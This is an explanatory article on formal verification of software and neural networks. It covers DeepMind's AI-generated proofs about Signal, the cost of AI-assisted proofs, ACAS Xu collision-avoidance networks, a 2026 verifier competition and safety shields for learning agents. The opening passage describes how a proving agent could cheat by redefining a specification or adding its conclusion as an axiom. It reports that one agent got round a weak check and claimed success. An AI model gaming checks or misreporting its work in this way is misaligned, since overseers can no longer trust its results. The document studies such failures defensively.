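An agent could still cheat by changing what it has to prove. It might redefine "secret" so that every value counts as secret, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. To prevent this, DeepMind's system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents writing and verifying security software in the language Ada/SPARK. One of them did get round a weak check and report success.

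A Lean file can also run ordinary programs while Lean processes it, so a hostile file could in principle interfere with the check. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted agent should therefore process the file in isolation and check the finished proof with a separate program.

An axiom that sounds reasonable and is added in good faith can still be false. For example, someone might assume that the cryptographic function H never gives the same output for two different inputs. If H has 256-bit outputs and accepts longer inputs, there are more inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. Lean could then use the false axiom to prove anything, including that a broken protocol is secure, just as it could with the rule that x/x = 1 even when x is zero. Cryptographers instead assume that no attacker can find two inputs with the same output in a realistic amount of time.

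### Faults that survive a proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* also describes defects in software that had passed verification. One program, which encoded data for a post-quantum scheme, was correct for only one of the scheme's parameter sets. Another derived keys in a transposed form. The prover could not detect these errors because nobody had given it a requirement that the programs violated.

People also make errors of this kind. In February 2026 CE Labs wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library. The consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) replied by reporting three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys, and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. This account comes from a critic in a public dispute.

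The other parts of the trusted base have failed too. The xv6 project found an error in its model of the processor, and the build tool for IronFleet reported success when its prover crashed.

A theorem can also be true but weaker than it looks. The slides *signal shot pre launch* describe a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that, for inputs below one gibibyte, decompressing compressed data always returns the original. But a "compressor" that only copied its input would satisfy this theorem too, if the decompressor copied it back. The AI's version did pass zlib's test suite, which would presumably have exposed such copying. The theorem doesn't cover corrupted files either, because it applies only to data the program compressed itself.

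DeepMind tested its specification by putting two long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. According to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof in each case that the altered code was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that the system identified the known flaws and showed that the protocol couldn't be verified with them present. A proof that the code is insecure is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, because an agent might fail by missing the right argument.

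The test shows that the specification isn't empty, since it rules out two mistakes that programmers made. But the researchers knew about both bugs, and two is a small sample. A larger test would use bugs that the specification's writers had never seen.

### How much of Signal the proof covers

Some press reports overstated the result. Tom's Hardware called it a complete formal proof and concluded that "Signal is safe", though it also warned that the proof probably wouldn't catch a malicious app that copied people's messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports more narrowly that the researchers verified a harness, a small program that calls the library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. This fits the paper's claim about unmodified code, because the harness can use library functions exactly as Signal's programmers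 wrote them and leave out the rest.

Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the proofs don't cover group chats, and that the researchers assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. The harness runs on Linux, while a phone runs a separately compiled app whose instructions may differ. DeepMind's statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, that the proofs reach "the exact code running on devices" therefore seems too strong.

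The machine description may also omit behavior that some attacks exploit. Tom's Hardware mentions registers, memory, system calls and processes, but not how long instructions take. If the description doesn't include timing, the theorem doesn't rule out timing leaks, and neither does seL4's confidentiality theorem. Attackers have often used such leaks to steal cryptographic keys.

Other projects are working on the missing parts. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that verified a library Signal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic. CryptoProver didn't change the library's executable code, but it verified only the portable version, not the versions that use a processor's vector instructions to work on several numbers at once. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) verifies and monitors models of the Signal and WhatsApp apps.

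Combining these results would require further proof. CryptoProver's proof is about source code and uses a verification tool called Verus, while DeepMind's is about machine code and uses Lean. Someone would have to show that CryptoProver's contracts imply the ones DeepMind assumed, and that the compiler preserved them. The light-bulb project needed the same kind of work between its layers.

Even a perfect set of contracts would depend on some facts about the world. For example, the ratchet needs random values that an attacker can't predict. A faulty change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, once made it possible to guess cryptographic keys generated on those systems, and no proof about a protocol would have prevented that.

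### The price of a proof

DeepMind did the work free of charge as a research project and hasn't disclosed what it cost. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its own cryptographic library, gives a better idea of the cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean, not counting theorem statements and supporting definitions. The average cost was "a few dollars per line of Rust code", though it varied widely with the algorithm and the AI model. The seL4 project cost $6 million for 8,700 lines of C, or about $690 per line.

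The seL4 figure includes years of salaries for designing a kernel and inventing ways to verify it, while the SymCrypt estimate seems to cover mainly the agents' work. SymCrypt also had published standards to use as specifications, but its proofs still weren't trivial. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the code that ships rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard. Even allowing for these differences, the fall in price is very large.

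Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days, roughly four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

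CompCert4Lean, a port of the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean, took six weeks in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the original proof took six years, but by the time of the port, other people had already written the compiler, specified it and found the main ideas of the proof. The port's speed therefore suggests that moving finished proofs between proof assistants has become practical, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work it would take to verify a new compiler.

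| Project | Length of proof | Reported time or cost | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks, cost undisclosed | Reviewed specifications, with help from earlier proofs about Signal |
| SymCrypt | 125,000 lines | A few dollars per line of Rust | Published standards, guidance for the agents |
| CryptoProver | Not given | Hours | Contracts and a trusted library of basic facts |
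| Move borrow checker | 39,000 lines | 27 working days | New proof strategies |
| CompCert4Lean | Not given | Six weeks | An existing compiler, specification and proof |

In every row, people supplied something difficult before or while the agents worked. UA.News reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of its code sped up DeepMind's analysis.

A proof also takes work after it is finished, because software changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's post-quantum ratchet. They run automatically whenever the code changes, and raise an error if a change breaks an invariant and might, for example, make the program crash. Machine-code proofs are harder to keep up to date, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions even if the source code stays the same. DeepMind's agents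 might repair their proofs quickly, but a single four-week project can't show how much work that would take over several years.

### Signal Shot

A separate public project, Signal Shot, also aims to verify Signal in Lean. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation set out its stages. They carry the name of Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda. The project first models the protocols and the attacker abstractly and states the security properties to prove. According to *signal shot pre launch*, the plan is then to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, a tool the SymCrypt project also uses, and to prove the translation correct with the help of AI.

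Proofs about source code are usually shorter, and Signal's engineers would find them easier to relate to their own work. But readers have to trust both Aeneas and the Rust compiler, whereas DeepMind's proofs don't require trusting either.

Signal Shot could still be valuable now that DeepMind has finished first. If two groups independently write specifications of forward secrecy for the same protocol, they can try to prove that one implies the other. Where the attempt fails, at least one group has probably made a mistake or left out a case. Proof checkers can't find such errors on their own. DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so others can compare their own specifications with them.

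### Specifications are the new bottleneck

DeepMind's researchers similarly report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications," in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. They also found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the existing literature on the protocol.

Automating proofs makes a project faster only up to a point. Suppose specification and review take 20% of the work and proof takes the other 80%. If agents reduce the proof work to nothing, a fifth of the original work remains, so the project goes five times faster. Better proof agents would give no further gain, because all the remaining work is specification and review.

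Agents can help with that work too. They drafted specifications for DeepMind and audited the finished development, flagging about 1% of the codebase for further review. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, people still had about 65,000 lines to examine. They also had to rely on the agents not to miss anything important in the rest of the trusted material, because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that an agent has flagged the right definitions.

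The worry in the 2015 survey now looks largely wrong about writing proofs, at least for well-specified code, but it remains reasonable about specifications and review. The worry was about teams racing to build a superintelligence. Such a team may be willing to spend a few dollars per line, but not to wait while scarce experts debate what the code should do.

Cryptography is also unusually well suited to formal verification. Its algorithms have published standards, and researchers have spent decades working out precise definitions of secrecy and authentication. Most software has no comparable standards or definitions. A payroll system, for instance, may have to reproduce tax rules with hundreds of exceptions, along with undocumented behaviour that other programs depend on. An agent could prove that such a system matches a specification, but someone would first have to decide which odd behaviours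 are bugs.

UA.News reports that AI-assisted verification needs further development before it can be extended to large bodies of code. DeepMind's researchers hope their methods will lead to verified firmware for medical devices and verified software for power grids. Verifying either would require assumptions about physical equipment and, for medical devices, about patients. These assumptions are much harder to write down than the rules of a protocol.

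Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a verification company, which has a commercial interest in this claim, but DeepMind's experience supports them. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which events happen. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that when the model does everything, the result doesn't establish that the code is correct, because any proof covers only the model's own description of the code and the requirements it chose.

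## ACAS Xu: proofs about a trained neural network

Programmers can say what each function in Signal's code is for, but nobody can do that for the numbers inside a neural network, because a training program chose them to fit examples. A proof about the network's behaviour has to start from those numbers. Much of the early research on such proofs used the same set of small networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. These networks stay fixed after training, which makes them an easier case than an agent that keeps learning.

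ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system. Its designers worked out the best advice for a very large number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

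### Ten properties of the networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle. Each has 300 artificial neurons of a common type called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

One of the properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The environment assumption φ is a region of the five inputs, and the requirement ψ is an inequality between the output scores. The Reluplex program searched that region for an input that breaks the inequality, and showed that none exists for any of the 42 networks it checked. This took just under eight hours in total, about 11 minutes per network.

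Other properties were harder to prove. One sets a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of four and a half days and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also ran out of time on a property about strong turns at large vertical separations.

Two properties were false. In one case, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The theorems apply only to a network's particular weights, so any property already proved for that network would need a new proof after retraining.

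The other false property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They discovered that the requirement was wrong only because they tried to prove it.

### Bounds, cases and branching

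A network with one input shows why such proofs are difficult. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where x lies between −1 and 2. The quickest way to bound y is to find the lowest and highest value of each term. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are correct but too wide, because they treat the two terms as unrelated. For y to be −1, x would have to be 2 in one term and at most 0 in the other.

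Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If x is at most 0, both terms are 0, so y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first term is positive, so y = x.
- If x is at least 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y always lies between 0 and 1. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, such as the first ReLU being off and the second on in the example, but a program still has to identify them.

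No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed this by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such pieces, they turned any puzzle of a famously hard type, known as 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

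Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output, then repairs it. It splits into two cases, ReLU active or inactive, only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

The leading tool today, α,β-CROWN, uses bounds that keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

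αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Applying the upper line to the first term of the example and the lower line to the second gives

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1).

With α = 2/3, the x cancels and the bound is 4/3. Similar lines with a slope of 1/3 show that y is at least −1/3. These bounds are much closer to the truth than −1 and 2, and finding them didn't require splitting into cases. If the requirement is that y stays below 1.5, the upper bound of 4/3 proves it.

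To prove that y never exceeds 1, the tool has to branch. It can split at x = 0. When x is at most 0, both terms are 0. When x is at least 0, the first term is x and the second is at least x − 1, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. This one split is enough, so the tool doesn't need to split again on whether the second ReLU is on. On a real network, it stops splitting a branch as soon as the bounds prove the requirement there, which may settle a huge number of cases at once. It searches for good slopes on a graphics processor, much as a training program searches for good weights. In the worst case, though, the number of branches still grows exponentially.

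### The competition of 2026

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three of them solved all 186 of the original ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the property on strong turns that Reluplex had been unable to solve. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

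Many of the other problems are about local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an image, the brightness of every pixel might change by up to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems.

| Problems | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
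|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | About 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be provable | Six image classifiers | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

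The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its verification problems involve only slight changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout such a small region, which leaves few cases to check. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of possible encounters.

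Training a network to be provable helps, but provable robustness is still well below ordinary accuracy. One of the image classifiers in the fourth row classifies 57% of its test images correctly, but only 35% are both classified correctly and proved robust to changes of up to 8/255.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Its developers had an AI tool, Claude Code, write it over two months, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. This matters because the competition doesn't require proofs that a small independent checker can verify, like those DeepMind's agents produced for Signal. The whole verifier therefore belongs to the trusted base. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know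 the answer.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on a set of problems its own team had designed to catch faulty verifiers. Vibecheck made no errors. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. But the designers had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have got the same perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

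### Collisions in the closed loop

Each ACAS Xu theorem concerns a single piece of advice. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move and on all the advice that follows. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over time, as small errors build up. For example, if a theorem limits a vehicle's sideways drift to 1 metre per second, the vehicle can still be 20 metres off course after 20 seconds.

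Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole system prevents collisions. To make the task as easy for the system as they reasonably could, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

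They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Only a finite number of different inputs could then occur, so a computer could run the networks on the ones that mattered, with no need to reason about ReLUs. They worked backwards from every possible collision, divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there, and repeated the step. If no chain of positions leads back to a normal starting position, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the rounded system is safe.

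The proof failed, usually within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as a much faster intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into that path.

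None of this contradicts the 2017 theorems. Katz and colleagues proved that a network always orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but the turn can still be too late or in the wrong direction. They left the question of whether the advice prevents collisions to future work. The networks were an early prototype, so these results don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

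Bak and Tran also compared their method with random testing. They simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were approaching the same height, and found about seven collisions. In all of them, the aircraft with ACAS Xu was flying at 343 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The theorem holds for the rounded system but may not hold for the original networks. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

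A manufacturer could install the rounding step in the real system, and the theorem would then apply to the software that flies. Rounding usually makes the advice slightly worse. The method also depends on having few inputs. With ten grid points per input, five inputs have 100,000 combinations, while a camera with a million pixels has 10 to the power of a million.

### Joining a network's proof to a system's proof

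It is also hard to state φ for a network that takes camera images as input. An engineer can define an intruder "directly ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody has a mathematical definition of all images that show a road.

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues approach this from the other end, with perception contracts. They ask which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane, the vision network estimates the distance as e, and the controller moves the car to

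d′ = d − e/2.

The car must stay within 1 metre of the centre. If the estimate is wrong by at most r metres, then |d′| ≤ |d|/2 + r/2, which is at most 1 whenever r ≤ 2 − |d|. The contract therefore limits the network's error to 2 − |d| metres, which is 2 metres at the centre of the lane and 1 metre at the edge. If the network always meets this contract, the car never leaves its lane, and the proof doesn't involve pixels.

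In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues developed methods for finding such contracts from a finite set of images. They tried the methods on lane tracking for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows rows of crops. The contracts also held up well on new images from test runs, but that evidence is only as good as the match between the test images and the real road. The proof covers the controller and the vehicle's motion, while the claim about the network is statistical. The helicopter's engineers likewise relied on tests to establish the contracts of the smallest components.

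Even when the inputs are simple enough for a proof, someone still has to translate the result from one tool to another. A network verifier works with scaled numbers, while the proof about the vehicle uses physical units such as metres and seconds. If a network represents 60,760 feet as 1, then "closer than 6,076 feet" becomes "less than 0.1". An engineer who writes 0.01 by mistake will prove a theorem about the wrong region, and neither tool will detect the error.

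The Vehicle language, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe in *Vehicle* (2024), is meant to close this gap. The engineer writes the property once, in the units of the problem. Vehicle translates it into a query for a network verifier, a training objective that encourages the network to satisfy it, and a statement that a proof assistant can use. In their main example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. A verifier shows that the network's output always stays within certain limits, and a proof in the proof assistant Agda uses those limits to show that the car never leaves the road, given bounds on the wind and sensor error.

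This is a closed-loop theorem about a neural network, which the early ACAS Xu proofs did not provide. But the proof assistant accepts the network verifier's answer without checking it, and the competition's error counts suggest that this answer is the part of the proof most likely to be wrong.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Most network verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. Certigrad's proof about a training program had the same gap, but here a small error can reverse a yes-or-no answer. Consider

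y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But the usual 32-bit format can't store any number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The sum rounds back to 16,777,216, and the machine returns y = 0 for every x in the range.

That network would have to be built deliberately, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem is also a practical one. They used an efficient search to find inputs on which an ordinary trained network violated robustness claims that a verifier had declared proved. They also constructed networks that mislead a faster, approximate kind of verifier.

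The verifier's arithmetic can be wrong too. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

In 2026 the competition's organisers tightened their rules on rounding. A counterexample now counts in full only if it breaks the property, with no tolerance, when a fixed version of standard software runs the network. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that results very close to the boundary still depend on the software that runs the network. One competing tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary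 processor. An engineer can also leave a margin, for example by proving that y is at least 0.51 when 0.5 is enough, and then show separately that rounding changes y by less than 0.01.

### Compact proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of networks that use only ReLUs, because their attention mechanism multiplies values that both depend on the input. Attention sets how much weight each word or number in the input gets. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied very small transformers whose task was to read K numbers and return the largest. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

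The obvious proof is to try every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, so a computer can run them all and find the exact accuracy. But with K = 20 there are about 10³⁶, too many for any computer to run.

A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works. These models give the most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. Suppose a proof shows that a 50 always gets far more attention than any number up to 40, and that the other numbers add too little to the output to change the answer. This covers every sequence that combines a 50 with numbers up to 40, without running the model on any of them. The proof is much shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy because it has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't check.

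The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of detail about how the model works, and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. For a given length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation behind the proof was more faithful to the model. A compact proof is therefore also a test of the explanation, since a plausible but wrong account of the model won't give a strong guarantee.

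The main obstacle was noise. Describing a model's weights by a simple pattern left small differences with no visible structure. Suppose 100 such differences can each change the output by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 or less. But a short proof can't include a check of each one, so it has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1. In a model with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is useless.

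Two studies soon extended the method to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) explains how the ReLUs in a one-layer transformer help it add numbers on a clock face, so that a proof can bound them without examining every input. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so only 14,400 pairs to try. The compact proof ran three times faster than trying them all, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is real progress in explaining the networks, but it saved little verification time because trying every pair was already fast.

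### The distance to a language model

Bound propagation has gone further than compact proofs, but the competition's dedicated transformer problems still use tiny models. These have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. Even so, the best tool, excluding ACT, failed on more than a third of the problems. The models also classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some larger networks in the competition contain transformer parts, but they take only four or five numbers as input. Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a step towards bounding the outputs of large GPT models.

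Even with better bounds, researchers would still have to decide which inputs a proof should cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. For images, researchers can limit the proof to slight changes in brightness, which should never alter the right answer. Text has no equally natural measure of a slight change, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph.

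The sentence problems in the competition show how researchers currently handle this. Some concern whether a chatbot would recognise that a user is asking if it is a robot. The designers rewrote each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as such a question. It succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes in the whole set, which also covers medical queries.

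Even those 418 proofs are about points in a box, and only indirectly about sentences. A new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, where the theorem doesn't apply, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, although most of the language understanding happens there.

Frontier models also lack a precise requirement to verify. "Return the largest of four numbers" and "advise a turn" have precise meanings, but nobody has written an inequality on a language model's output scores that means "this answer will not help someone build a weapon".

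## Agents that keep learning behind a verified shield

The ACAS Xu proofs covered networks with fixed weights. A learning agent's next update can make it prefer an action that the proof had ruled out. Verifying each new version from scratch would take about 20 months of computing for an agent that updated itself 80,000 times, at the 11 minutes per network that Reluplex needed for one ACAS Xu property. Many of the proofs would also fail, because an agent that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) starts with poor policies.

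The remedy is to prove a theorem that holds for every policy, so that the agent can keep learning. Engineers put a small fixed program, the shield, between the agent and the world, and prove that the system stays safe whichever of the actions the shield permits the agent chooses. seL4's integrity theorem similarly doesn't depend on the programs that run above the kernel. But a shield for a car or a water tank also needs a model of what each action does to the physical world.

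### How to compute a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety property and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists the ways the environment might respond to each action. It can leave out probabilities and anything that doesn't affect safety, but it must include every response that can happen.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the inflow valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to experiment because the designers don't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

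The method treats this as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks any response the model allows. A program first removes every state that breaks the safety property, such as a full tank. It then removes every state in which each available action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until it finds no more to remove.

Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The level could rise to 100, so the program removes this state. In the next round it removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to wait, because that could lead to the state it has just removed.

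The remaining states form the winning region, W, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action a in state s if every next state that the model allows is in W:

permitted(s) = {a : every possible next state after a is in W}.

A tank with 94 litres and a closed valve is in W, because the agent can keep the valve closed. But opening the valve could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank.

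The proof is a short induction. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another state in W. An agent that starts in W therefore never leaves it, however it chooses among the permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model would then make a violation possible, whatever the agent did afterwards.

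The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the agent doesn't need any information about the shield, but it may never learn to avoid forbidden actions. If it doesn't learn, the shield has to stay in place after training.

In their experiments, computing a shield took two seconds or less for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Shielding can speed up learning partly because the agent can learn from both the blocked action and its replacement. In the Atari game Seaquest, shielding prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

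These problems are small. The tank's game has 602 states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, as it does with the grid that Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu.

### A car that keeps enough room to stop

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list all its states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) instead use models written in a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A formula then takes the place of W.

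Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. It can brake at a rate B or accelerate at a rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. If the car brakes now, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, so it is in a safe state if the obstacle is at least that far away.

If the car accelerates for ε seconds, it travels εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It then needs another (v + Aε)²/(2B) metres to stop. Adding the two distances gives the condition for permission to accelerate:

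distance ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. The shield lets the car accelerate at a distance of 43 metres but makes it brake at 42.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use an equivalent condition for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. They write the theorem as

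Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Init is the condition that the train starts with enough room to stop, and Safe means that it hasn't passed the end. Ctrl allows the train to brake at any time, or to accelerate if the condition holds. Plant describes the motion until the next decision. The star repeats both steps any number of times, and the square brackets mean that Safe holds after every possible run. Because Ctrl doesn't specify which permitted action the train takes, one proof covers every policy, including those the agent hasn't learned yet. At run time, the shield only has to evaluate the formula for each proposed action.

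### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose rain reduces the braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². The car now needs about 53.0 metres of clear road to accelerate safely, but the shield still calculates with 5 m/s² and allows it to accelerate at 42.8. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 metres left, and it needs 51.0 to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The theorem is still true because it only covers cars that can brake at 5 m/s².

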